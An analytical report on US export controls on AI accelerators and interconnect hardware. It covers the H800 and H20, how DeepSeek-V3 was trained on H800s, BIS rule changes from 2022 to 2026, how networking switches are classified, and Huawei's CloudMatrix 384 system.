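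The cut also left the scale-out network unchanged, so an H800 cluster can transfer data between servers as fast as an H100 cluster. DeepSeek's engineers write that each of their H800 servers has eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapters to compensate for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's H100 servers have the same eight adapters as standard.

### How DeepSeek-V3 used the H800

The best-documented large training run on these chips is that of DeepSeek-V3, described in a technical report (DeepSeek, 2024). The company used 2,048 H800s, in 256 servers of eight chips each. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which each token uses 37 billion. In most layers, each token uses one shared expert and eight others that a router picks from 256.

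The engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. Tensor parallelism also saves memory by splitting layers across chips, so they had to save memory in other ways. They recomputed some intermediate results in the backward pass instead of storing them, kept others in 8-bit form, and moved a running average of the weights to the servers' main memory.

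That left expert parallelism as the main source of network traffic. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer across 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to cross InfiniBand to reach their experts and again to return. The company estimates that this communication took about as long as the computation. If the chips had alternated between the two, they would have spent around half their time waiting for data.

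DeepSeek also designed the model itself to reduce traffic between servers. Each of the eight servers holds 32 of a layer's experts. For each token, the router adds up the two highest expert scores on each server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals, and chooses eight experts from those. A token crosses InfiniBand once per server, however many of its experts are there, and NVLink carries copies to the chips that hold them. A token therefore makes at most four crossings, where it could otherwise make eight. A router that picked experts at random would need about 5.3 servers per token, so the average saving is nearer a quarter. Tokens are sent to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halves the data on the outward trip. The results come back at 16 bits, because accuracy suffers otherwise.

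On the H800, the chip's own processing units do the forwarding. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132, about 15%, to pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink, move it in and out of memory, and add up the experts' results. Its engineers wrote low-level code to keep this work from disturbing the other 112. They would have preferred separate hardware for the job, and in both DeepSeek papers they ask chip makers to build it.

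The remaining step was to hide the traffic behind the arithmetic, using a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. Each piece of a training batch goes through four stages at every layer:

1. attention, in which the model relates the tokens to one another;
2. dispatch, which sends tokens to their experts;
3. the experts' own computation;
4. combine, which brings the results back.

DualPipe runs one piece's forward pass alongside another's backward pass, staggered so that one computes while the other communicates. It also feeds pieces into both ends of the pipeline at once to reduce idle time at the start and finish. DeepSeek reports that DualPipe hid almost all of the expert traffic behind computation.

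### What the adaptations cost and recovered

The most visible drawback is the 20 reserved units, which take up to 15% of the chip's processing units away from the model, though an H100 owner running the same kind of model would also have to give up some units to move data. DualPipe requires two copies of the weights in memory, which DeepSeek calls minor because it spreads the experts so widely. The second copy may also have been avoidable, since *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work found the two-ended feeding unnecessary. The four-server limit sometimes keeps a token from an expert that the router would otherwise have selected. DeepSeek gives no figure for the effect on the model's quality, though it reports that its 8-bit arithmetic raised the error on smaller test models by less than 0.25%.

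The cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate the full 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which agrees with the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for the main run. Each training step took 19.9 seconds, and the chips were idle for 2.1 of those seconds while the pipeline filled and emptied. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts utilisation at 43.7%, slightly above the 41% that Fernandez and colleagues measured on H100s. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because the 43.7% is a share of the chip's 16-bit peak and DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. Utilisation is about 22% of the 8-bit peak.

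The export version of the chip caused less of DeepSeek's trouble than readers of the two papers might assume. The four-server limit reduces traffic on InfiniBand, which is no slower on an H800 than on an H100. NVLink had spare capacity even after its bandwidth was cut. DeepSeek calculates that in the time InfiniBand took to bring a token to a server, NVLink could deliver it to an average of 3.2 experts there, or about 13 experts over four servers, while the model uses only eight. On H100s the exchange would have run at much the same speed. The main thing the engineers lost through the cut was the option of tensor parallelism, which would have been an easier way to save memory.

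DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of $5.576 million doesn't settle the matter either. It is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and it excludes all earlier research and experiments, so it leaves out the months that engineers spent on the adaptations. But that work mostly needs to be done only once. DeepSeek has published its software for exchanging tokens between experts, and the next developer can start from there.

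A single run is also limited evidence. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody can measure the difference directly. It designed the model around its network, and a developer with a conventional dense model cannot copy the routing. A company that tried and failed to work around slow links would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. The run was also modest in size, at 2,048 chips. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384, but the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek may have been limited more by the number of chips than by the speed of their links.

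Faster links make a larger difference in serving, though here too the H800's reduced bandwidth is not the main cause of the slower speed. DeepSeek's engineers estimate the best possible speed when each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending the tokens out and back over 400-gigabit InfiniBand takes about 121 microseconds. Two groups of tokens take turns in each of the model's 61 layers, so one token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds and a user gets at most 67 tokens per second. The same calculation for Nvidia's 72-chip NVLink rack gives about 1,200 tokens per second. The engineers stress that these figures are theoretical and untested. An H100 cluster would have the same limit of 67, because its NVLink also connects only the eight chips within a server.

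### October 2023: density replaces link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its rule on 17 October 2023, fourteen months before DeepSeek published its report. The revised rule stated that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the BIS press release of the same day, announced that the agency was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter. It cited public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effects.

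In the rule's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered a comment about how to calculate the transfer rate by saying that it "retains this parameter". But the revised entry, 3A090, has no such parameter, and exporters must follow the entry, not the introduction.

Under the new test, a TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to subject a chip to controls, so the test covered the A800 and H800 whatever the speed of their links. The rule's general effective date was 17 November, but the restrictions on the most powerful chips applied from 23 October, according to Goujon and Kleinhans.

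With the link-speed limit gone, BIS turned to performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, to deal with buyers who might combine many weaker chips. Suppose a maker divides the H100, which has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, into four chips. Each has a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but it also has a quarter of the silicon, so its performance density is still 19.45, far above the limit of 5.92. To get below that limit, the maker would have to spread each quarter over 669 square millimetres. The four chips would then use more than three times as much silicon as one H100 for the same arithmetic.

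Even then, the chips would fall under a second tier, 3A090.b, which BIS added for data-centre chips somewhat below the main limits. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter may ship these chips to China under a licence exception, but must notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days for an answer. To fall outside this tier too, each of the four chips would need an area of almost 2,500 square millimetres, about three times that of the largest single die current machines can print.

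The density test has no effect below a TPP of 1,600. Ten chips that each have a tenth of the H100's processing performance therefore need no licence under 3A090, provided that they sit on separate boards. The cost of the much larger network discourages buyers from taking this route. The new test therefore still depends on links being expensive, even though BIS removed link speed as a criterion.

The table applies the 2023 test to several data-centre chips. Goujon and Kleinhans supply the figures for all except the H20 and the H800, which shares the H100's die.

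| Chip | TPP | Density | Needed for China after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Licence |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Notification |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Nothing under 3A090 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 2.45 | Nothing under 3A090 |

The performance density threshold of 5.92 is just under the A100's 6.04, so BIS again appears to have used that chip as its reference point. The threshold also covers Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card whose efficiency for its size gives it a high density. This surprised Patel and colleagues, because the L4 is well below anything that even supporters of strict controls wanted to restrict.

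### How the H20 fitted

A week after the rule came out, Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not design another chip for China, but Nvidia then produced the H20. They had argued that the density test would force Nvidia back to something like the V100 of 2017, and that adding blank silicon would not help because the rule accounted for it.

The H20 uses the H100's die with most of its arithmetic disabled. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, a little over 1% below the 2,400 at which notification starts. Dividing the TPP by the die's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 that would also have triggered notification. The forecast was close on arithmetic, because the H20 is only 18% faster than the V100.

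But the new test did not measure link or memory bandwidth. Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.35 TB/s on the H100. In the H800, its earlier chip for China, Nvidia had weakened the links and kept the arithmetic strong, but in the H20 it weakened the arithmetic instead. The H20 therefore has about 15 times as much NVLink bandwidth as the H800 for each unit of arithmetic.

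The H20 was much worse than the H800 for training. It takes almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H800, so a cluster equal to DeepSeek's would need about 13,700 of them, with proportionally more servers, switches and cables. But a system serving only a few users at a time spends most of its time reading weights from memory, which the H20 does faster than the H100. *Ban the H20*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at peak, and has 25% less delay per token when few users share the chip. The 20% is almost exactly the difference in memory speed. Nvidia could export the H20 without a licence until April 2025, when BIS began requiring one by letter.

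### For and against the original test

The 2022 test measured interconnect bandwidth, a physical property that makes a chip useful in a cluster. When BIS dropped the test, gaming cards with high computing performance came under control, and the agency had to write an exemption for most of them. According to CSET, a chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is unrestricted below a TPP of 4,800 and needs only notification for China above it. The RTX 4090 went from having no requirement to needing notification. To decide whether a chip qualifies, officials and lawyers look for data-centre features and read the maker's advertising, which is a less objective test than a bandwidth limit in gigabytes per second.

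A fixed link limit would also have become stricter with time. DeepSeek's method hides the expert traffic only while computing and communication stay in proportion, as the company points out. Nvidia cut NVLink bandwidth by 56% to make the H800. A version of its Rubin chip would need a cut of at least 83% to get under the same 600 GB/s limit, and Rubin has far more computing capacity to keep supplied with data. BIS made its "nearly comparable" judgement when the H100 was the newest chip on sale, and that judgement might not have held for later chips.

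The 2022 test did not limit a chip's computing speed if its interconnect bandwidth stayed under the limit. Nvidia could have sold each new generation to China at full computing speed with slower NVLink, and even a Rubin with poor interconnect would have outperformed the A100 that BIS set out to restrict. The limit also applied to the part of the system that developers could most easily do without, since they could change how they split the model across chips and could still buy fast InfiniBand.

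If the 2022 rule had joined its two tests with "or" instead of "and", it would have stopped the H800 because of its arithmetic performance and later the H20 because of its link speed. It would also have covered the chips inside network switches, which carry far more than 600 GB/s but do no AI arithmetic, and BIS told one commenter that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. BIS could instead have controlled every chip above a certain TPP and used link speed to sort the weaker ones. The 2023 rule has this structure but uses performance density instead of link speed. Using density addressed small, efficient chips but left Nvidia free to sell a large chip with low arithmetic performance, full-speed links and fast memory.

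## How networking equipment is regulated now

No US rule names NVLink or InfiniBand or bans either technology in itself. Since BIS dropped its 600 GB/s test in 2023, a Chinese buyer's chances of obtaining networking equipment have depended on whether it comes with controlled chips, how the exporter classifies it, who the buyer is and what machine it will go into.

As of December 2026, a complete NVLink rack needs a licence that BIS would very probably refuse. A switch sold on its own is harder to classify. Whether it needs a licence for sale to an ordinary Chinese company depends largely on the meaning of "specially designed" in an entry that dates from an earlier generation of computers.

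### Systems that contain controlled chips

According to the eCFR, 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip reaching the limits in 3A090. A server with eight H100s falls under the entry, and so does a single tray of accelerators from a 72-chip rack, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by shipping the rack in pieces. NVLink switches shipped inside the rack are part of the controlled computer.

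Most servers also encrypt data, and encryption products have their own codes, 5A002 and 5A992, with much lighter requirements. To stop exporters from choosing the easier code, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to these and several other entries. A server that would otherwise fall under 5A992 is classified as 5A992.z if it contains a controlled chip, and then needs a licence for China, just as a 4A090 computer does. Another .z paragraph covers equipment that links computers together and contains a controlled chip.

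A switch shipped alone normally has no such chip. Some NVLink and InfiniBand switches can add up gradients as data passes through, but they do far too little arithmetic to approach a TPP of 1,600, so 4A090 doesn't cover them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on data centres, keeps to the same list of items. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's new licence requirement applies to 3A090 chips other than high-bandwidth memory, 4A090 computers, the .z items, and related software and technology. Under the rule, links between data centres matter only for adding up computing power across sites.

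### The older entries for linking equipment

Entry 4A003.g comes closest to controlling interconnect. It covers equipment "specially designed" to aggregate the performance of digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2 GB/s per link in one direction. Every modern cluster exceeds that speed. Nvidia's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual* describes a switch with 64 ports that each carry 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, which is 25 times the threshold. A Blackwell chip's 18 NVLink connections also carry 50 GB/s each in one direction, for a total of 900 GB/s.

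The entry excludes several things a cluster needs:

- internal connections such as backplanes and buses;
- passive equipment, which would include plain copper cables;
- "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers", a description that probably fits the adapter cards in each server.

The remaining item, the switch, needs a licence for China if it belongs in 4A003.g, because that entry is controlled under National Security Column 2 and the Commerce Country Chart marks China in that column. Licence Exception GBS is available for 4A003.g, but only for countries in Country Group B, which does not include China.

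It is less certain whether the switch belongs in that entry. Under the EAR, equipment is broadly "specially designed" if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the function the entry describes. An Ethernet switch carries web pages, video and office traffic as readily as gradients, so its maker can plausibly deny that it was built for aggregating computers. That argument is weaker for InfiniBand, which came from supercomputing and has few other uses, though a maker could still describe an InfiniBand switch as general networking equipment. A lower entry, 4A994.j, covers equipment that merely provides "external interconnection" of computers at more than 80 megabytes per second, and items in that entry need no licence for an ordinary Chinese buyer.

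An NVLink switch usually sits inside one rack, so its maker could call it internal equipment, like a backplane. But that might bring it under 4A003.c, which covers assemblies designed to combine processors so that their "adjusted peak performance" (APP) exceeds 70. APP is an older measure than TPP and counts only 64-bit arithmetic. It is the sum of the processors' speeds in trillions of operations per second, each multiplied by 0.9 for a "vector processor" or 0.3 for any other.

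The rules treat processors that share memory in hardware as one computer and add up their performance, but treat processors joined by a local network or through input/output controllers as separate computers. An H100, which performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, scores about 20 or 60 depending on the weight. Eight H100s connected by NVLink, which lets one chip read another's memory directly, have a combined score of at least 161. If they are connected only by InfiniBand, they count as eight separate computers, each scoring below 70.

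A loose NVLink switch for a 72-chip rack could easily connect enough chips to exceed the limit of 70. A B200 does about 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so even at the lower weight 72 of them score 864. On this reading, the switch needs a licence for China under National Security Column 1. However, Nvidia has cut 64-bit speed sharply on several AI chips, so a switch meant only for those chips might stay under the limit.

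| Possible code for a loose switch | What puts it there | Ordinary buyer in China |
|---|---|---|
| 4A003.c | Combines processors past an APP of 70 | Licence |
| 4A003.g | Designed to aggregate computers, over 2 GB/s per link | Licence |
| 4A994.j | Designed to connect computers, over 80 MB/s | No licence |
| 5A991 | Other telecommunications equipment | No licence |
| 5A002 | Strong encryption | Usually a licence exception |
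| 5A992 | Mass-market encryption | No licence |

Encryption controls can apply to switches because they often encrypt their management traffic, and some encrypt the data they carry. Licence Exception ENC allows exports of many 5A002 products to non-government buyers in China, in some cases only after BIS has reviewed the product. The exporter must still check whether the switch also fits 4A003. Nvidia's look-up page lists the codes it applies to its products and whether they are eligible for ENC, but Nvidia does not guarantee that the codes are correct.

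Chinese companies have obtained InfiniBand, since DeepSeek trained on it. Suppliers may have classified the switches outside 4A003, or BIS may have licensed their export. DeepSeek's papers describe how the network works but don't cover how the company bought it.

### The supercomputer rule

A switch whose export classification code does not require a licence may still need one because of where it is going. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a control on supercomputers in October 2022, and it remains in § 744.23 of the EAR. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) of 64-bit computing power, or at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is enough space for 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. A note to the definition describes a typical supercomputer as thousands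 of closely coupled processor cores joined by networking technology, which is also a fair description of an AI cluster connected by InfiniBand or Ethernet.

The definition of a supercomputer does not depend on its purpose, so about 1,500 H100s qualify whether they simulate nuclear explosions or recommend videos. However, the thresholds are based on number formats that AI training hardly uses. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s have very little 64-bit speed. At a standard 32-bit rate of about 67 trillion operations per second each, they total 137 petaflops, so the cluster appears to fall below the thresholds. Another thousand H800s in the same space would put it over the 32-bit threshold.

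The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “Advanced-Node Integrated Circuits,” and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment End Use Controls* requires a licence when the exporter knows that a covered item will help to build, install, run, maintain or repair such a machine in Macau or a D:5 country. A replacement for a broken switch is therefore treated the same as the original. No licence exception, including ENC, overcomes this part of the rule.

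The supercomputer rule covers chips in six entries, and computers, electronic assemblies and components in six entries that include 4A003, 4A994, 5A002 and 5A992. It does not list 5A991, so an Ethernet switch classified only under that entry is not covered. A switch in 4A994 is covered, although it is no more sensitive for an ordinary buyer. A lawyer might also argue that a free-standing switch is not a computer, assembly or component, but that argument seems a poor one to rely on because the supercomputer will not work without the switch.

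BIS normally reviews licence applications for Chinese supercomputers with a presumption of denial. It presumes approval for end users headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country holds a majority stake. It decides case by case when a foreign-made product does the same job and needs no licence under the section. As Chinese switches improve, exporters of American switches will have a better argument for case-by-case review.

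### Listed buyers and foreign-made switches

The Entity List names companies and institutions that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. For most Chinese entries, a supplier needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items such as ordinary cables. BIS put the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the list in 2015 and added four more in 2021. A separate rule restricts supplies to Chinese military users, including items under low-level control codes such as 4A994 and 5A991.

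A listed company may buy through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended the extension. The suspension was due to last until 9 November 2026, so an exporter selling to such a subsidiary now has to check whether BIS has renewed it.

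These rules apply only to items subject to the EAR, and a switch made abroad isn't automatically one of them. This limit is relevant to Nvidia's InfiniBand business, which came from Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020. A foreign-made switch comes under the EAR if it passes through the United States, contains enough controlled US content or meets a foreign direct product rule. In 2022 BIS wrote one such rule for items bound for Chinese supercomputers and widened another for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. A foreign-made switch for one of those customers is therefore much more likely to need a US licence than the same switch for an ordinary company.

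### The H20 letter

The government reintroduced link speed as a criterion by letter in April 2025. According to Nvidia (2025), the government told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS does not publish such "is-informed" letters, but a company has to tell investors about one that costs it billions.

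Nvidia's filing (2025) describes a licence requirement for the H20 and any other circuits that achieve the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applies to exports to China and other D:5 countries, and to companies headquartered there. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. § 744.23 allows BIS to impose a licence requirement on that ground by individual notice, without showing that the exporter knew of any plan to use the chips that way.

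This made the H20's own link and memory speeds the new limits, which closed the gap the October 2023 rule had left. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department also restricted AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

Taken literally, Nvidia's summary covers more than accelerators. The 64-port InfiniBand switch moves 51.2 terabits per second counting both directions, or 6,400 GB/s, about seven times the H20's NVLink bandwidth. "Any other circuits" with the H20's interconnect bandwidth could therefore include the chip inside that switch. BIS probably did not intend this, since the sentence is about AI processors and BIS told a commenter in 2023 that it did not want to control telecommunications equipment. The wording also comes from a securities filing, and the letter itself may be narrower.

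Because of the letter, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, as part of a trade truce, the US government signalled that it might allow H20 sales. Nvidia would still have to apply for licences.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned to stronger chips on 15 January 2026. Its new policy offers case-by-case review, in place of a presumption of denial, for a chip that has both:

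- a TPP below 21,000;
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but faster memory, at 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which only just qualifies, and memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. Nine months after restricting the H20, BIS thus opened an export route for the H200, which has over six times the H20's TPP.

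The route also covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States first. A re-export directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial, as does an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in Germany. The company is therefore more likely to get a licence for a data centre in China than for one abroad.

The rule also caps export volume. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total that US customers have received for use in the United States since the product's first US deliveries. If US customers have received a million H200s, at most 500,000 may go to China and Macau. A chip designed only for China, as the A800 and H800 were, would have no US sales, so its cap would be zero. The policy is also limited to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published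 the rule.

The applicant must show that exports will not delay any US order or divert foundry capacity from US customers. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, rule out military and other prohibited uses, and list any remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other countries.

An independent laboratory then tests each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in the deal. It can test a sample it chooses from a batch. It confirms the application's figures for TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory inside the chip's package.

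BIS defines interconnect bandwidth much as it did in 2022, but now excludes connections to other chips in the same package and sets no upper limit. A chip with faster NVLink than the H200's could qualify if the applicant declares the speed and explains any change since the model's launch. The test guards against a maker shipping a faster chip than it declared. It doesn't limit how large a cluster the buyer can build, and nobody tests the switches.

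#### Conditions on trained weights

The same rule also restricts what is trained on the chips when the buyer or end user rents out computing, which the rule calls Infrastructure-as-a-Service. The applicant must verify that neither the cloud provider nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the licence application, or without BIS's authorisation. The provider and its customers also may not give military users, listed entities or other prohibited parties remote access to "any algorithm" trained on the chips.

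BIS attached this duty to a licence for hardware, so it applies whether or not the weights have a code on the Commerce Control List. It remained in force after the separate weights entry was removed in November 2026. The duty does not appear to cover a Chinese company that trains on its own H200s and rents none of them out.

The condition could severely restrict cloud customers. Many Chinese developers release their weights for anyone to download, so the weights reach more users than a licence application could name. Read literally, the clause forbids this without BIS's permission. It would be hard to enforce, because an exporter in California has little means of knowing which of a Chinese cloud's customers trained a given file or where they sent it. BIS can refuse the exporter's next licence but has no way to recall weights already released.

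BIS expected the policy to add about 100 licence applications a year. Case-by-case review does not require it to approve any of them. US law keeps individual licence decisions confidential, so outsiders cannot count the approvals directly.

### Four shipments

A supplier sending a 72-chip GB300 rack to a cloud company in Shanghai would need a licence for the whole rack under 4A090 or a .z paragraph, because it contains 3A090 chips. The January policy wouldn't help, because each chip's TPP is far above 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is about 8,000 GB/s, above the 6,500 limit. BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. An application for a server with eight H200s would have a better chance if the applicant met all the conditions.

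If the supplier instead sends only an NVLink switch for such a rack, 4A090 does not cover it, and the licence requirement depends on how the switch is classified. It needs a licence under 4A003.c or 4A003.g, but may not under 4A994. The supplier should also ask what the switch is for, because it works with Nvidia's chips and a few compatible designs, and nobody in Shanghai could easily have obtained a GB300 rack lawfully. If the supplier knows that the switch will be used to repair a smuggled rack, the sale violates the EAR's General Prohibition Ten, however the switch is classified.

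The least settled case is an InfiniBand switch sold to a commercial cloud in Shanghai. The supplier can ship it to a small cluster without a licence if it can justify classifying the switch under a code such as 4A994 or 5A992 and the customer is neither listed nor military. It would need a licence to supply a cluster of 3,000 H800s in one hall, because that cluster meets the definition of a supercomputer. The supplier's duty depends on what it knows, but it may not ignore signs of a large cluster, such as an order for several hundred switches.

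The same switch would need a licence if it were going to the National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou. The centre is on the Entity List, so the requirement applies whatever the switch's classification code, and it would cover even EAR99 cables. § 744.23 would also require a licence if the switch were for a machine above the threshold. BIS would very probably refuse the application.

### Licensing switches and optical modules separately

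BIS could settle the classification question by writing an entry that covers data-centre switches by speed alone. One advantage is that officials would have fewer switches than chips to track. With 64-port switches in two layers, a full-speed network for 2,048 accelerators needs 96 switches, or about one for every 21 chips. Of these, 64 connect to the chips and 32 connect those 64 to one another. A control could also cover optical modules, the plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light for links too long for copper cable.

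Speed does not distinguish AI clusters from other users of networking equipment. A video service or a bank may buy the same Ethernet switches, so a limit low enough to hamper training would cover them too. Entry 4A003.g avoids this by covering only "specially designed" equipment, but whether each product fits that description is then open to dispute. A fixed speed limit also becomes outdated, as the 2 GB/s limit has.

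Officials met related problems in 2006, when they replaced an earlier formula for computer performance with APP. They had considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), all the alternatives either raised "definitional problems" or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. For a single chip, that objection is now much weaker, because the January 2026 rule defines interconnect bandwidth in two sentences and requires the applicant to disclose it. For a switch, BIS would still have to choose between the speed of one port, the total speed of all ports and the size of the network the switch can support, and manufacturers would design around whichever measure it chose.

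The more serious objection is probably that Chinese companies make their own switches and already sell many of the optical modules that American data centres use, so requiring a licence to send such modules to China would achieve very little.

### Limiting links in the chip

The alternative is to let the buyer have the chip but limit how many other chips it can work with. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments on technical ways to stop large numbers of controlled chips from training powerful models together. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, described one design in 2024, called a "fixed set". The maker assigns each chip to a group before export. Chips exchange data at full speed within their group but very slowly with anything outside it. A company could serve models on one group but could not easily join hundreds of groups for a training run.

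DeepSeek's success with the H800 shows why such a limit would have to be severe. In the 32-chip layout for a 70-billion-weight model, exchanging gradients between copies takes less than 0.2 seconds at 50 GB/s and would take about 1.8 seconds at 5 GB/s. A training step may last 20 seconds, so the developer could overlap either exchange with computation. The exchange would fill most of the step only below about 0.5 GB/s, a hundredth of the speed of an ordinary InfiniBand port, and the developer could respond by exchanging gradients less often.

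The group would also have to be small. A group of 72 chips would hold either the whole 32-chip layout or one of the 64-chip groups across which DeepSeek spread its experts, so the heaviest traffic would never leave the group.

Restricting NVLink alone would not work, because InfiniBand adapters connect to the chip through PCIe. The lock would have to cover every input and output, as the 2022 test did, while still letting in the model and users' requests. It would also have to withstand an owner who can work on the chip in a laboratory and has a strong motive to defeat the lock. A software lock is easier to remove than one built into the silicon, but a silicon lock requires a new chip design and would not affect accelerators already sold.

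This would cause some problems for legitimate customers. Accelerators fail regularly in large clusters, and an operator now swaps in a spare within hours. With a fixed set, the maker would have to authorise the spare before it could join the group. A foreign buyer might also worry that a chip with a lock controlled from the United States would stop working in a dispute, and buy a slower chip without the lock.

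## Chinese networking hardware and training with less communication

Chinese developers could partly offset a limit on American links by buying comparable equipment at home and by training with less of it. Since 2025 Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, has sold a scale-up network that carries about twice as much data in total as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, though it needs more than five times as many chips and nearly four times the electricity. Researchers have also trained models across distant sites that exchange results only once every few dozen or few hundred steps, but this method still needs fast links inside each site. Accelerators are probably scarcer in China than networking equipment.

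### How CloudMatrix 384 works

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a third of a GB200 chip's 2,500 trillion. Huawei compensates by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in one scale-up network, which Huawei calls a supernode.

Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its rack with copper cables, which are cheap and use little power but can carry such fast signals only a metre or two. Huawei's 384 chips fill 12 racks and their switches fill another four, so Huawei connects them with optical fibre.

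Each of the system's 48 servers holds eight Ascend chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The Ascend chips and ordinary processors connect to the switch chips in their own server, which connect to a further layer of switches for the whole supernode. A second network carries traffic between supernodes, much as InfiniBand does between Nvidia racks, and a third leads to the rest of the data centre. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes the memory of all the chips as shared, so one chip can copy data directly into or out of another's memory anywhere in the supernode.

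SemiAnalysis compared the system with Nvidia's GB200 rack in April 2025:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Accelerator memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one way (TB/s) | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Electricity (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

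Each Ascend chip has 350 GB/s of one-way scale-up bandwidth, compared with 900 GB/s for a GB200 chip. But the Ascend chip is also slower, so it needs less bandwidth. It gets 0.45 GB/s for each trillion operations per second it can perform, while the Nvidia chip gets 0.36. By this measure, Huawei's network is slightly better matched to its chips than Nvidia's is, and the weak part of Huawei's system is the chip.

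Huawei's design needs many optical modules and more electricity. Each chip has seven 400-gigabit links with a module at each end, which makes 5,376 modules, and the scale-out network brings the total to 6,912, or 18 per chip. CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's racks for the same amount of arithmetic. The extra load is about 317 kilowatts, which costs roughly $220,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is a disadvantage, but it is unlikely to deter a buyer who can't get Nvidia's racks, because the machine itself is worth millions of dollars.

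### Results on Ascend chips

The best published measurements are for serving. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that the system ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size as DeepSeek-V3, at 1,943 output tokens per second per chip while producing each user's next token in under 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek has reported about 1,850 tokens per second per chip for its own H800 service. To reach 1,943 tokens per second, Huawei spread the model's experts over 320 dies (a 910C chip consists of two), which is practical only because the scale-up network connects that many dies. With a stricter limit of 15 milliseconds per token, output dropped to 538 tokens per second per chip.

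These are Huawei's own results, and the comparison is with an older Nvidia chip in eight-chip servers. Nvidia's 72-chip rack should do much better. Still, a Chinese company can evidently serve a very large mixture-of-experts model on a Chinese network at about the speed DeepSeek got from American equipment.

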